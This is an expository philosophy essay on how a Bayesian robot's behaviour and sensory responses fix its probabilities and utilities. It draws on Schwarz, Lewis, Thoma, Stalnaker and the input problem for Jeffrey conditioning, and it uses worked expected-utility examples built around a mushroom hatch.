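# Functionalist models of a Bayesian robot: how behaviour fixes its probabilities and utilities, and why formal constraints are not enough

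## The robot, its probabilities and utilities, and the question of their content

A Bayesian agent is an idealised decision-maker with a degree of belief in every proposition it can consider. Its degrees of belief obey the laws of probability, and it chooses the act with the greatest expected utility, which is roughly the average value of the act's possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists use this model for people, animals and machines. According to functionalism, a physical system has a given belief or desire if some state inside it plays the right role in linking its sensory input, internal changes and behaviour. A functionalist can use the Bayesian model to describe that role. It is unclear how far this description determines what a machine believes and desires, since its circuits and movements might fit one set of beliefs and desires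 or a great many.

In *Imaginary Foundations*, Wolfgang Schwarz (2018) imagines how to build a Bayesian robot. Its job is to find things such as mushrooms, tennis balls or landmines. It has a database of probabilistic information about its surroundings, and sense organs that bring in more. For illustration, Schwarz supposes that the database holds English sentences, each paired with a number between 0 and 1. The sentence "there is a mushroom to the left" might be paired with 0.8.

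What makes that 0.8 a degree of belief that there is a mushroom to the left? It can't be the English words, because the robot doesn't read English. If its designer replaced every sentence with a serial number throughout the program, including the database, the robot would still roll to the same places and pick up the same things. Having it say the sentences through a loudspeaker wouldn't help either. In his textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Schwarz remarks that an artificial agent could believe in extraterrestrial life without producing the sounds "there is life on other planets", and could produce them without believing it. A number between 0 and 1 doesn't have to be a degree of belief, since a battery gauge contains one too. These are examples of what philosophers call the problem of intentionality, which is to explain what gives a swarm of particles, or a box of circuits,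 beliefs and desires about anything.

### Worlds, probabilities and utilities

A possible world is a maximally specific way for things to be, one that leaves no question open. If W is the set of all worlds, a proposition is a subset of it, containing the worlds at which the proposition is true:

A ⊆ W

The proposition that there is a mushroom to the left is the set of all worlds with a mushroom to the left. Propositions in this sense are not sentences. The textbook's chapter *Belief as Probability* gives the example of the temperature in Edinburgh, where "it is 10°C" and "it is 50°F" are two sentences that express the same proposition.

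A probability function P gives each proposition a number from 0 to 1. It gives W itself the number 1, and it adds up over propositions that cannot be true together:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B), if A and B have no world in common

With finitely many worlds, the probability of a proposition is the sum of the probabilities of the worlds where it is true. Suppose the robot distinguishes four worlds: a mushroom on the left only (0.5), on the right only (0.1), on both sides (0.3), and on neither (0.1). Then its probability that there is a mushroom on the left is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. These numbers measure the robot's confidence, not how often mushrooms turn up, although a sensible robot will let what it knows about those frequencies guide its confidence.

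Conditionalisation is the standard rule for learning. When the agent becomes certain of some evidence E, and learns nothing else, its new probability for any proposition is its old probability conditional on E:

P_new(A) = P_old(A | E) = P_old(A and E) / P_old(E), if P_old(E) is above 0

When the agent learns E, it in effect rules out the worlds where E is false and scales up the probabilities of the rest until they sum to 1. If the robot learns that there is a mushroom to the right, two worlds remain, with prior probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3, and its probability for a mushroom to the left falls from 0.8 to 0.3/0.4, or 0.75.

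The utility function V gives each world a number for how good that world is by the agent's lights. Most propositions contain many worlds, some better than others, and the V of a proposition is the average over them, weighted by probability:

V(A) = the sum, over all worlds w in A, of P(w | A) · V(w)

Richard Jeffrey built decision theory this way in 1965, as *The Utility of Pleasure Is a Pain* (1992) notes, with basic utilities for worlds and expected utilities for everything less specific. In modern usage, utility covers whatever moves the agent, from bodily cravings to moral principles. It has no special connection with pleasure, so a robot that feels nothing can have a V. Until the early twentieth century, many writers did identify utility with pleasure and the absence of pain.

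Finally, expected utility. An act leads to different outcomes depending on circumstances that the act does not influence, which decision theorists call states. The expected utility of an act a is

EU(a) = the sum, over all states s, of P(s) · V(a and s)

and the agent picks an act for which this number is at least as high as for any alternative. The result can go against the likeliest outcome. In the textbook's example you have found a mushroom that is probably a delicious paddy straw (0.8) but may be a poisonous death cap (0.2). A good meal is worth +1, death −100, and going hungry −1. Eating scores 0.8 · 1 + 0.2 · (−100) = −19.2, so you had better go hungry.

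### The hatch

Most of what follows uses one small decision problem. The robot has gathered some mushrooms and stands in front of a hatch. It can carry the mushrooms through (L) or stay put (S). A mechanism behind the hatch is set either to keep any mushrooms that arrive (K) or to destroy them (D). The robot's act does not affect the setting, and the robot never finds out which setting it was. Its probability for K is 0.6 and for D 0.4.

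| | K (0.6) | D (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| L: carry the mushrooms through | 10 | 0 | 0.6 · 10 + 0.4 · 0 = 6 |
| S: stay put | 2 | 2 | 0.6 · 2 + 0.4 · 2 = 2 |

The robot carries the mushrooms through.

K and D are proper states because the setting is independent of the act. The textbook gives an example where this independence fails. A student draws up a table to decide whether to study for an exam, with "will pass" and "won't pass" as the two states. In each column, not studying comes out better because it adds some fun, so not studying seems the better choice whatever happens. This reasoning is wrong because studying affects whether the student passes.

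The robot will never learn whether K or D is true, because once the hatch has closed, no signal that reaches it will differ between them. The 10 in the table is therefore the utility of the mushrooms' being safe in the store, not of any reward signal or pleasant surprise the robot might get later. We then need to explain what could make it true that a machine values the fate of mushrooms it will never encounter again. Its choice is consistent with that description, but also with others. Even if we hold the utilities fixed, carrying the mushrooms through is the better act whenever P(K) is above 0.2, since 10 · P(K) is then greater than 2. So the choice alone can't show whether the robot's probability for K is 0.6, 0.3 or 0.9.

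### Functionalism

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) defines functionalism as the doctrine that what makes something a particular type of mental state is its role in the system it belongs to, not what it is made of. In an example it acknowledges is simplistic, pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce anxiety, the belief that something is wrong with the body, the desire to be out of that state and, unless a stronger desire interferes, wincing or moaning. If a certain kind of neural activity plays this role in humans and a silicon state plays it in an android, both are in pain when they are in those states. Philosophers call this multiple realisation, and it is why a robot can serve as a test case for a theory of belief.

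The role includes relations to other mental states. This is the main difference from behaviourism, an older view that tried to equate each mental state with a disposition to behave. Beliefs and desires produce behaviour only in combination. Gene may believe that it is going to rain but leave his umbrella at home because he likes singing in the rain. Similarly, in the hatch example, a robot with the same 0.6 for K would stay put if it valued kept mushrooms at 3 instead of 10, since 0.6 · 3 is 1.8, which is less than 2.

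Functionalists define all the states at once to avoid the apparent circle of explaining belief through desire and desire through belief. They take the whole theory of how the states interact, replace each mental term with a variable, and claim that there are states which stand in just these relations to one another, to stimulation and to behaviour. The result is called a Ramsey sentence, after Frank Ramsey, whose technique Lewis applied to the mind in 1972. Schwarz draws a parallel with physics in the textbook. Newton gives laws about what mass and force do, such as that a body accelerates at a rate equal to the force on it divided by its mass, and these laws fix what "mass" and "force" mean, though he never defines either word.

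Applied to the Bayesian model, the recipe yields Schwarz's answer in *Imaginary Foundations*, that an agent has a particular P and V if and only if it is in some state that plays, at least to a good approximation, the role the model attributes to P and V. Functionalists disagree about whether the belief is the state that plays the role or the more abstract property of having some such state. Schwarz's earlier *Functionalism and the nature of propositions* treats that choice as optional, and the question about the robot's 0.8 has the same answer either way.

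Some philosophers would deny that the robot has beliefs in any sense, because they tie belief to language, conscious thought and concepts. Schwarz grants that on such a demanding conception it is doubtful whether robots, or even cats and dogs, have beliefs, but he uses the word in a less demanding sense. I see no reason to object, provided that the less demanding notion has a definite content of its own, which remains to be seen. Saying that beliefs in general arise from perception and combine with desires to produce action does not by itself explain what makes a state the belief that a mushroom is to the left, rather than that a stone is, or that the mushroom is to the right.

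### Karl

David Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, posed this question about a man called Karl. Suppose we know everything about Karl as a physical system: how he moves, what forces he exerts, what light and sound he absorbs, the masses and charges of his particles, and his entire physical history. These facts include causal and counterfactual dependences, such as what Karl would have done if other light had reached his eyes. They also include the facts a functionalist needs, namely that Karl has some state or other that realises a certain pattern of causes and effects. They don't include what Karl believes, desires or means, and the problem is to work that out from them.

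For Karl there are three unknowns: his beliefs and desires as we would express them, the same beliefs and desires as he would express them, and the meanings of his sentences. The mushroom robot has no language, so only the first of these arises. The method Lewis favours for Karl also starts with that unknown. Lewis first works out Karl's beliefs and desires, treating his speech like his other bodily movements, and then turns to the meanings of his sentences.

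Lewis stresses that he is asking "how do the facts determine these facts?", not how anyone could find out what Karl believes. The all-knowing observer who works out Karl's opinions from facts about his particles only dramatises the question, which can be stated without him. The same distinction applies to the robot. An engineer who reads the labels in the database or telephones the programmer may well get the right answer about what the robot believes. But neither the labels nor the programmer's word makes that answer right, since the robot would have the same beliefs if the labels were lost and the programmer were dead.

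Lewis presupposes that the physical facts determine the rest, to the extent that anything does, so two Karls who were physically exactly alike could not differ in what they believed. He calls this a minimal materialism. It is minimal because he would let the physics include astral bodies if there were any, and because it does not imply that facts about belief can be stated in the language of physics. Nor does it imply that the physical facts single out one P and one V. On Lewis's view, whatever the physical facts leave undetermined is indeterminate, and he leaves it open at the outset whether the problem has one correct solution or several.

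For Lewis, our common-sense theory of persons connects the physical facts with the beliefs. This theory is a mass of platitudes about how beliefs, desires and meanings normally relate to one another, to sensory input and to behaviour. Something counts as Karl's system of beliefs and desires if and only if it more or less conforms to these principles. The claim that nearly every human being has such a system is a further, empirical one, but it is so well confirmed that we take it for granted. Lewis places decision theory at the very core of the common-sense theory, as an orderly statement of platitudes about belief, preference and choice. If he is right, conforming at least roughly to expected utility theory is part of what it takes to be a believer, rather than something economists discovered about believers that might turn out to be false.

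### What the bare model leaves open

The definitions above do not yet specify a functional role that a physical thing could play. One gap concerns the robot's inputs and outputs. Conditionalisation needs a proposition E, but the camera sends the database a pattern of electrical activity, and a small cube nearby can produce the same pattern as a large cube further away. Similarly, L is a proposition, but the robot sends a current to its wheels. We still need to specify which propositions correspond to which signals and movements, without already assuming what the robot believes.

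The model also includes a set W of possible worlds. The textbook uses "possible world" for a maximally specific proposition, but does not offer this as an informative reduction of either notion. To make room for sensory signals, Schwarz enlarges the space of worlds with what he calls an arbitrary set, on the ground that the identity of its members makes no difference to how the robot functions. Probability theory requires the modeller to choose some objects or other. This raises the question of how much else in the model is also the modeller's choice, and how much belongs to the robot.

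A third gap concerns which pairs of P and V to rule out. The laws of probability and conditionalisation permit some very strange beliefs. If you arrive on an island firmly convinced that a hundred green birds there would be followed by a pink one, and you then see a hundred birds, all green, conditionalisation will make you confident that the next bird is pink. Your beliefs would still be coherent. Schwarz therefore expects the bare model to allow too many assignments, many of them far from anything we would accept as the agent's real beliefs and desires. He refers to Lewis's constraints on what an agent may believe and desire for the remedy.

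We must also choose between causal and evidential expected utility. At the hatch, K has probability 0.6 whether or not we suppose that the robot carries the mushrooms through, so L scores 6 and S scores 2 on both versions. The versions can disagree when an act is evidence for a state that it does nothing to bring about. The best act for a given P and V may then depend on which version we use, and so may the P and V that an interpreter infers from the act.

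## How a functional role picks out beliefs and desires

### The role of a pair of functions

The simplest functionalist account uses only the rule for choice. In *Functionalism and the nature of propositions*, Schwarz says that a pair (P, V) licenses an act if no available act has greater expected utility relative to P and V. An agent has the probabilities P and the utilities V if it is in a state that tends to cause the acts that (P, V) licenses. If P gives K a probability of 0.6 and V gives mushrooms safe in the store a utility of 10, the pair licenses carrying the mushrooms through the hatch. The robot has these probabilities and utilities if it is in a state that makes it carry the mushrooms through the hatch and would also make it act as the pair licenses in other decision problems. The word "tends" allows for occasional failures, such as a jammed wheel.

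Schwarz himself calls this account inadequate but does not explain why. One reason is that it leaves out how the robot got into its state. Suppose a robot's camera is unplugged and its internal state changes at random every minute. During any one minute, its state may cause exactly the acts that some pair of probability and utility functions licenses. On this account, the robot then has a full set of beliefs and desires for that minute and an unrelated set for the next, although nothing around it influences either. We expect beliefs to respond to what an agent sees, and to last when it sees nothing new.

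So the role needs a clause about sensory input. In *Imaginary Foundations*, Schwarz makes the new probabilities depend on the old ones as well as on the signal, because attaching a fixed belief to each signal could wipe out what the robot already knew. Suppose the small nearby cube and the large distant one are equally likely to produce their shared camera signal, and the robot already has good reason to give 0.9 to the small cube. Conditionalising on the signal leaves the 0.9 unchanged, whereas a fixed response of 0.5 for each cube would discard the robot's reason for favouring the small one.

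More fully, a state plays the role of P and V if it tends to cause the acts that (P, V) licenses and if, when evidence E arrives, it tends to give way to a state that plays the role of P(· | E) and V. Here P(· | E) is the result of conditionalising P on E. Between pieces of evidence, both functions stay the same. Evidence doesn't change the V of any world, but it can change the V of a less specific proposition.

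### Lewis's definition of fit

Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, combines these clauses in a definition of when a pair fits an agent. His probability function is the one the agent starts with, before any evidence. It sums up the agent's dispositions to form beliefs, so what the agent believes after evidence E is P(· | E). V represents the agent's basic values. The definition uses three terms:

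- Evidence E *yields* a state S if receiving E would put the agent into the total state S. We interpret S as containing the beliefs P(· | E), together with the desires that result from averaging V by those probabilities.
- P and V *rationalise* an act after E if these desires rank the act at least as high as any alternative.
- P and V *fit* the agent if every possible course of evidence E yields a state that would cause an act that P and V rationalise after E.

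Suppose the robot can see, before it chooses, whether the hatch is rusty. Its starting function divides the worlds like this:

| | K (keeps mushrooms) | D (destroys them) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean hatch | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Rusty hatch | 0.05 | 0.35 |

The total for K is still 0.6. If the robot sees a clean hatch, its probability for K becomes 0.55/0.6, or about 0.92, so carrying the mushrooms through scores about 9.2, while staying put scores 2. If it sees rust, its probability for K becomes 0.05/0.4, or 0.125, and carrying them through scores 1.25. The pair therefore fits only if a clean hatch would put the robot into a state that makes it go, and a rusty hatch would put it into a state that makes it stay. This holds even if the robot never meets a rusty hatch, because the definition covers all the evidence it might receive.

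Before giving the definition, Lewis lists some principles that a good interpretation should respect. If we interpret a state as an intention to raise one's hand, it should normally make the hand rise. If looking at round objects usually puts the agent into a certain state, we have reason to interpret that state as a visual experience of roundness, and to interpret its usual effect on the agent's beliefs accordingly. In the definition, only the condition on behaviour remains a test. The response to evidence is a matter of interpretation, because we take whatever state E yields to contain P(· | E). So two pairs that always rationalise the same behaviour after the same evidence fit equally well, whatever is going on inside the agent.

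Lewis admits that his simplifications are "dire". He leaves out beliefs about one's own place in the world, intentions, changes in basic values, the limits of the agent's logical abilities, and what he calls the causal aspect of rationalised behaviour. His definition ranks acts by the average value of the worlds where the agent does them, which is the evidential version of expected utility. He doubts that any of these omissions affects the conclusion he draws from the definition, that fit leaves far too much undetermined.

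### One choice and many choices

Lewis assigns P and V as a pair because behaviour depends on both together. At the hatch, let p be the robot's probability for K and k the utility of safe mushrooms, with the other utilities as before. The robot carries the mushrooms through if p · k is greater than 2. Only the product matters, so we can't first find out what the robot believes and then work out its desires, or the other way round.

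We can learn more by giving the robot other choices. Suppose there is a second hatch, with a linked mechanism that always has the opposite setting, so that it destroys mushrooms whenever the first hatch would keep them. There is also a third hatch that tosses a coin, and the robot gives 0.5 to its keeping the mushrooms. Here is what three candidate pairs imply:

| | p = 0.6, k = 10 | p = 0.1, k = 30 | p = 0.9, k = 3 |
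|---|---|---|---|
| First hatch or stay put? | 6 against 2: first hatch | 3 against 2: first hatch | 2.7 against 2: first hatch |
| First hatch or linked hatch? | 6 against 4: first hatch | 3 against 27: linked hatch | 2.7 against 0.3: first hatch |
| Coin hatch or stay put? | 5 against 2: coin hatch | 15 against 2: coin hatch | 1.5 against 2: stay put |

All three pairs yield the original choice. If the robot would also prefer the first hatch to the linked one, that rules out the pair with a probability of 0.1 for K. If it would use the coin hatch instead of staying put, that rules out the pair with a utility of 3 as well.

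Many other pairs remain possible, such as 0.7 and 12, but we can narrow them down in the same way. We can replace the coin with a device that has a 0.55 chance of keeping the mushrooms safe, and then with one that has a 0.65 chance. If the robot prefers the first hatch to the 0.55 device, and the 0.65 device to the first hatch, it gives K a probability between 0.55 and 0.65. This inference assumes that the robot would rather have the mushrooms safe than destroyed, and that it believes the stated chances. Both assumptions are about its attitudes, so a rival assignment on which they are false could still make sense of the same choices. Given suitable axioms about preference, we can use representation theorems to prove from this kind of comparison that choices determine P and V up to certain transformations.

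### Dispositions to choose and states that cause choices

Suppose two robots would move in the same way whatever signals they received. One has a database of probabilities, a list of utilities and a processor that computes expected utility. The other has an enormous table that lists a movement for every possible history of signals. By Lewis's definition, the same pairs of probabilities and utilities fit both robots.

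If having beliefs and desires is just having certain dispositions to choose, the two robots have the same beliefs and desires. If beliefs and desires are instead internal states that cause choices, whether the robots share them depends on how much internal organisation the role requires. Schwarz's simple account requires only some state that tends to cause the licensed acts, and the overall state of the robot with the table qualifies. A more demanding functionalist would require one part of the machine to carry the probabilities and another to carry the utilities, and only the robot with the database has such parts.

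Philosophers of economics have a related dispute about what economic models describe. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, define behaviourism as the view that preferences and beliefs are only constructs that redescribe dispositions to behave. Mentalism is the view that they capture real phenomena, as real as electrons. Functionalism is supposed to be a form of mentalism that takes no stand on the details of the brain. Clarke, in *Functionalism and the Role of Psychology in Economics*, argues that functionalism can't easily be both mentalist and neutral about those details.

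His example is Eve, who assigns a utility of 100 to hearing an Aerosmith song, a utility of 80 to hearing a Beyoncé song, and a probability of 0.25 to the top card of a deck being a diamond. Prospect I gives her Beyoncé if the card is a diamond and Aerosmith otherwise, and prospect II does the reverse. Prospect I has an expected utility of 0.25 · 80 + 0.75 · 100 = 95, and prospect II has 85. Eve therefore ranks certain Aerosmith first, then I, then II, then certain Beyoncé. A functionalist adds that Eve's brain contains three variables, whatever they are made of, that function as her two utilities and her probability. If they had other values, she would choose whatever maximised expected utility by those values.

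Clarke's argument is about hypotheses that connect circumstances to probabilities and utilities, and these in turn to choices. Suppose one such hypothesis is that spending time with Aerosmith fans would raise Eve's utility for Aerosmith to 100, and so on for other circumstances. Suppose also that we know only what she would choose in each circumstance. Her circumstances can affect her choices only through her brain, so each of them must put her brain into some state. We can therefore define "utility 100 for Aerosmith" as being in any of the brain states that result from circumstances in which, according to the hypothesis, her utility for Aerosmith is 100. If we define every other value in the same way, the resulting variables respond to Eve's circumstances, and lead to her choices, as the hypothesis predicts. Beyond the pattern of inputs and outputs, then, the hypothesis adds only the claim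 that these collections of brain states are genuine variables.

Some collections of states clearly aren't the values of a genuine variable. *Solid*, *liquid* and *gas* are, but many would deny that *red solid or blue liquid* and *blue solid or red liquid* are. Clarke presents functionalists with a dilemma about which collections count as variables. If they accept any collection of brain states, their hypothesis is no stronger than a behaviourist's. If they impose a serious restriction, such as requiring all the values of a variable to be states of the same small region, they make a risky claim about the brain, which is what they wanted to avoid.

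Functionalists can reply that a restriction need not mention regions or materials. It could require that we be able to change a variable while leaving the rest of the system alone. Suppose an engineer changes the database robot's entry for K from 0.6 to 0.1. The robot should then stay put at the first hatch and prefer the linked hatch to the first. In the other robot, changing a single entry would not have all these effects. This difference lies in the causal organisation of the two machines, not in their materials. Clarke also allows, in a footnote, that his argument may run into difficulties if the same variable appears at several stages of a process. This happens all the time in a Bayesian agent, because it updates on each new piece of evidence starting from the probabilities that the last one produced.

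Clarke finds the condition about possible changes attractive, but he thinks it has an awkward consequence. If we could in principle set a consumer's utilities to any values, we could make her prefer 100 apples to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to none, none to 1 and 1 to 99. He doubts that anyone's choices are so malleable. This is no problem for the robot, since an engineer can store any numbers in it. For people, functionalists could restrict the condition to some range of values around the actual ones, which seems reasonable because the role only has to hold approximately. I think this answers the charge of collapse, but it also means that whether people have probabilities and utilities in this demanding sense depends on how their brains work, and they might turn out not to have them.

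### Thoma's case for the behavioural reading

In *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, Thoma (2021) argues that we should stop looking for such states when we use decision theory. She defends a behavioural reading, on which preferring one outcome to another means that the agent chooses it or would choose it. P and V are then a convenient way to represent a pattern of choices. This reading applies to any agent that chooses consistently, whatever its psychology. Researchers have applied decision theory to rats and pigeons as well as people.

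Most philosophers object that preferences in this sense can't explain choices, because they just are choices. Everyday explanations do better by citing a belief and a desire. Thoma argues that even if we take the preferences in decision theory to be mental states, they are the wrong kind of thing for everyday explanation. In her example, she drinks coffee one morning and tea the next, although both are available on both days. Her flatmate explains that she prefers the taste of coffee, but wanted to keep her nerves down before an important meeting on the second day. If he tried to build a decision-theoretic model with just two outcomes, *coffee* and *tea*, he couldn't say that she strictly prefers one, since she chose each once. He couldn't say that she is indifferent either, because each day she would have stuck to her choice even if it had been slightly less convenient. He would have to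 describe the outcomes in more detail, including the caffeine, the meeting, whether she is late and whether the milk is running low.

The model attributes to her preferences between very specific outcomes, whereas we would ordinarily explain her choice by a general liking for coffee and a wish to be calm. Citing the specific preference explains very little. If we ask a child why she swapped one picture card for another and she says "because I preferred it", we still don't know what she liked about the new card. People also often choose without forming any attitude to such a detailed outcome. Someone who is half asleep may make coffee thinking only of coffee. Her choices can still be consistent if the thought of a meeting would have stopped her. An unconscious process may weigh the taste against the nerves, but Thoma sees no reason to suppose that it forms a detailed preference before producing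 a choice. She extends the argument to probability and utility, because in these models they too concern detailed outcomes.

Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, defends the opposite view, on which preferences are overall comparative judgements and the theory of rational choice reformulates everyday explanations. Thoma (2023), in *Reply to Hausman*, points out that Hausman concedes that the constraints of decision theory are idealisations. A functionalist like Lewis has a better reply, which is that we can ascribe a V that covers very specific outcomes without implying that the agent has formed a separate attitude to each. Stalnaker (2004), in *Lewis on Intentionality*, quotes Lewis's comparison with a map. A map may show that Collingwood is east of Fitzroy, but no scrap of the paper shows that and nothing else. Similarly, a single state of the sleepy coffee drinker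 could make it true that she would rank thousands of detailed outcomes in a certain way. Her disposition to think again if there were a meeting is part of what we describe when we ascribe a V to her.

This reply doesn't answer Thoma's point about explanation. The V of "I drink coffee" is an average over all the worlds where the agent drinks it, so it might be low even for someone who loves the taste, if she expects to drink coffee mainly on miserable mornings. Thoma notes that preferences between simple propositions in Jeffrey's theory differ from everyday likings. P and V may therefore describe an agent's attitudes correctly without showing which feature of an outcome attracted her.

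But the behavioural reading can't replace functionalism as an account of what gives an agent its beliefs. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts a limited mentalism, on which descriptions of an agent's options have to agree with what the agent believes or perceives. In a case from Clarke, Eve wanders into a café without knowing that it plays Beyoncé, so we shouldn't conclude that she prefers Beyoncé. An economist may take such beliefs for granted, but we can't when we ask what makes it true that the robot gives K a probability of 0.6.

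### Whether role fixes content

The account so far uses a state's functional role to settle both what kind of attitude it is and what it is about. On a popular alternative, the role settles only whether the state is a belief, a desire or something else, and some other fact settles its content. That fact might be a causal connection between a concept and things in the environment, or the purpose for which a representation evolved. Schwarz, in *Mental content and functional role*, attributes this division to Jerry Fodor, Fred Dretske and Barry Loewer, and argues that it can't be right.

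The role of a desire for coffee is, roughly, to cause behaviour that the subject believes will get her coffee. Most desires don't have this role. Suppose a state had it, but causal or evolutionary facts gave the state the content that horses can fly. It wouldn't be a desire that horses can fly, because it wouldn't make the subject do what she thinks would bring that about. It wouldn't be a belief or a hope that horses can fly either, because it would have the wrong role for those too. And it couldn't be a desire for coffee, because its content would be about horses. Schwarz concludes that no such state is possible, and the only explanation he can think of is that a state's role constrains its content.

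A defender of the division might say that evolution and learning make mismatches rare. Animals whose representations of food steered them towards something else would have starved, so we should expect the state that tracks coffee to be the one that sends people to the coffee pot. But Schwarz claims that mismatches are impossible, not just rare. The defender could call an occasional mismatched state a malfunctioning desire. That may be tolerable for one state in an otherwise normal mind, but it is much harder to accept for an agent all of whose desires are like this, because their supposed contents would have nothing to do with anything she does.

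Another reply is that Schwarz changes the content of the desire but leaves the beliefs alone. If the subject wants horses to fly and also believes that walking to the kitchen will make them fly, her walk to the kitchen makes sense again. Stalnaker argues from this sort of consideration in his book *Inquiry* (1984). In his example, Mary plays the cello at three in the morning to annoy her neighbour Fred. On Twin Earth, an imaginary planet just like ours, a duplicate of Mary has the same dispositions to behave, but her attitudes are about a duplicate of Fred. So Mary's dispositions don't settle that her attitudes are about Fred. According to Schwarz, Stalnaker then goes further and claims that these dispositions entail nothing at all about the content of her attitudes, because "the content of belief and desire cancels out".

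Schwarz answers that the generalisation doesn't follow and seems obviously false. Most complete hypotheses about an agent's beliefs and desires don't fit everything she is disposed to do. Schwarz's own beliefs and desires, for example, would make no sense of Mary's playing the cello at that hour. Stalnaker's later paper claims, more carefully, that we can rationalise just about any beliefs by adjusting the desires. This is compatible with Schwarz's answer, because behaviour may exclude most pairs of P and V even if it excludes hardly any P on its own. Similarly, in the equation x + y = 10, any value of x is possible if we choose y to match, but most pairs of numbers are not solutions.

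The story about flying horses also gets harder to maintain as we consider more of the subject's behaviour. If she stops going to the kitchen when the pot is empty, we have to say she takes an empty pot as a sign that the walk won't make horses fly. If she stays in her chair when someone brings her a cup, we have to say she believes the cup has the same effect on horses as the walk. An interpreter can keep adding such beliefs, and Lewis has a general argument that some perverse assignments will survive every such test. So Schwarz is right that role constrains content, but the constraint may be too weak to pick out the contents we would ordinarily ascribe.

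Stalnaker proposes to strengthen it by looking at what causes an agent's beliefs. In everyday psychology, perceptual beliefs are about the agent's surroundings, they change with perceptual evidence, and most of them are true. If these facts help to determine content, we can't give Mary whatever beliefs we like and then adjust her desires, and we can say that her attitudes are about Fred because he is the one she has been dealing with. Stalnaker applies the causal constraints to an agent's beliefs and intentions as a whole, rather than connecting concepts to objects one at a time, and he also requires that the beliefs and intentions make sense of her behaviour. Schwarz's objection doesn't apply to this view because behaviour still helps to fix the content.

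From Lewis's point of view, the drawback is that content now depends on the surroundings. Suppose two robots of the same design stand in front of identical hatches in different cities. By Stalnaker's standard, each has a belief about its own hatch, so the two beliefs differ in content. Lewis is interested in a narrower kind of content that the robots share. He describes two men who have each heard of a pretty town called Castlemaine, but the towns are different ones at opposite ends of the earth. Only one of the men believes that Castlemaine in Victoria is pretty. In the narrow sense they believe alike, because each believes that he has heard of a pretty town of that name. The robots also believe alike in this sense, because each gives a probability of 0.6 to the proposition that the hatch in front of it keeps mushrooms.

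## How sensor signals and motor commands connect to the probabilities

In Lewis's definition of fit, the evidence E is a proposition, but the robot's camera produces only a pattern of voltages. We need a rule for getting from the voltages to the new probabilities, and such a rule is surprisingly hard to find.

### The input problem

Conditionalisation requires each experience to make some proposition E certain. In Schwarz's example, he looks out of his window and sees water running down the street. Looking would not have ruled out that the liquid was vodka, that a film crew was making artificial rain, or that an LCD screen had replaced the window, if he had taken those possibilities seriously. "It is raining" is therefore a bad choice for E, and other ordinary propositions about the street are no better.

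Classical empiricists held that experience makes us certain only of how things appear. Schwarz objects that we are often unsure or mistaken about appearances, and that it is unclear how facts about appearances fit into a naturalistic account of the mind. This view also wouldn't help with the robot, since we would then have to explain what gives it beliefs about appearances. We could say instead that an experience carries the information that it is raining if rain causes experiences of that type across a range of nearby possible worlds. But this doesn't settle how beliefs should change in response to the experience. Someone who knows that a crew films rain scenes here only on dry days should become less confident of rain when she sees drops on the window.

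Richard Jeffrey tried to do without certainty. In his example you glimpse a tablecloth in poor light and come to give 0.6 to its being green and 0.4 to its being blue. Suppose the experience bears directly only on the colour, so that your probabilities conditional on each colour stay the same. Then your new probability for any proposition A is a weighted average:

P_new(A) = P_old(A | E₁) · x₁ + … + P_old(A | Eₙ) · xₙ

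In Jeffrey conditionalisation, E₁ to Eₙ are mutually exclusive propositions that cover all the possibilities, and x₁ to xₙ are their new probabilities. If your new probabilities for a cloth's colour are 0.6 for green and 0.4 for blue, and you think that a green cloth would be linen with probability 0.9 and a blue one with probability 0.4, your new probability for linen is 0.6 · 0.9 + 0.4 · 0.4 = 0.7.

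Rudolf Carnap asked Jeffrey in their 1957 correspondence where the 0.6 comes from. Carnap had considered a similar rule and given it up because he couldn't answer that question. Without an answer, the rule excludes very little. Schwarz's blog post *The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning* explains that the formula follows from the probability calculus whenever the probabilities conditional on each Eᵢ stay the same. If you look at some tea leaves and become 90 per cent confident that the stock market will collapse, you can still obey the formula.

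We can't solve the problem by assigning each type of experience fixed values x₁ to xₙ, because your response to the glimpse should depend on what you already believe about the tablecloths in the house. In 1978 Hartry Field proposed, in effect, that an experience should instead change the odds by a fixed factor. Daniel Garber replied in 1980 with a case in which you look at the cloth twice.

Suppose the first glimpse raises your probability for green from 0.3 to 0.6. The odds go from 3:7 to 3:2, which is a factor of 3.5. On Field's proposal, another glimpse from the same spot in the same light multiplies the odds by 3.5 again, which raises your probability to 0.84, and a third raises it to about 0.95. So on this proposal, you could become almost certain that the cloth is green by glancing at it repeatedly in bad light.

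Schwarz thinks the case is also a problem for any other rule that uses only the experience and your previous beliefs about the world. A new glimpse should hardly change your 0.6 if that probability comes from an identical glimpse a moment ago, but it is fresh evidence if the 0.6 comes from something a friend told you. You may remember the earlier glimpse, but the ordinary proposition you remember will be something like "the cloth looked somewhat more green than blue", which is true of many experiences that differ in their evidential value. Even if the new glimpse differs from the earlier one because a cat has come out from under the table, it still adds little about the cloth. James Hawthorne let the update depend on earlier experiences as well, but then the agent's current probabilities no longer contain everything from its past that matters for its next response.

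Jonathan Weisberg argued in 2009 that the input problem has no solution. Suppose a glimpse supports the hypothesis that the cloth is green, and you later learn that the lighting was tricky. This should make you less confident that the cloth is green. But if you treated the lighting and the colour as independent before the glimpse, and then Jeffrey conditionalised on green and not-green, they remain independent, so learning about the lighting can't change your confidence about the colour. Schwarz replies that green and not-green were the wrong propositions to use. The glimpse connects colour and lighting, so the list E₁ to Eₙ has to include hypotheses about the lighting, your eyesight and whether you are dreaming. This meets Weisberg's objection, but Jeffrey wanted to avoid the elaborate observation sentences that strict conditionalisation seemed to require, and his own examples now need propositions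 that are nearly as elaborate.

### From signals to tags

In *Imaginary Foundations*, Schwarz looks for a solution by designing the robot's response to its camera. The designer might start by giving each signal S fixed probabilities for the conditions that could have caused it, based on how often each condition occurs with S. As we saw with the small nearby cube and the large distant one, this design erases whatever the robot had already found out. The robot also couldn't learn that it has moved to a place where S usually comes from large cubes.

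It is better to fix the probabilities in the other direction. A sensor model π gives the probability of each signal under each condition, and Bayes' theorem supplies the rest:

P_new(Eᵢ) = π(S | Eᵢ) · P_old(Eᵢ) / the sum, over all j, of π(S | Eⱼ) · P_old(Eⱼ)

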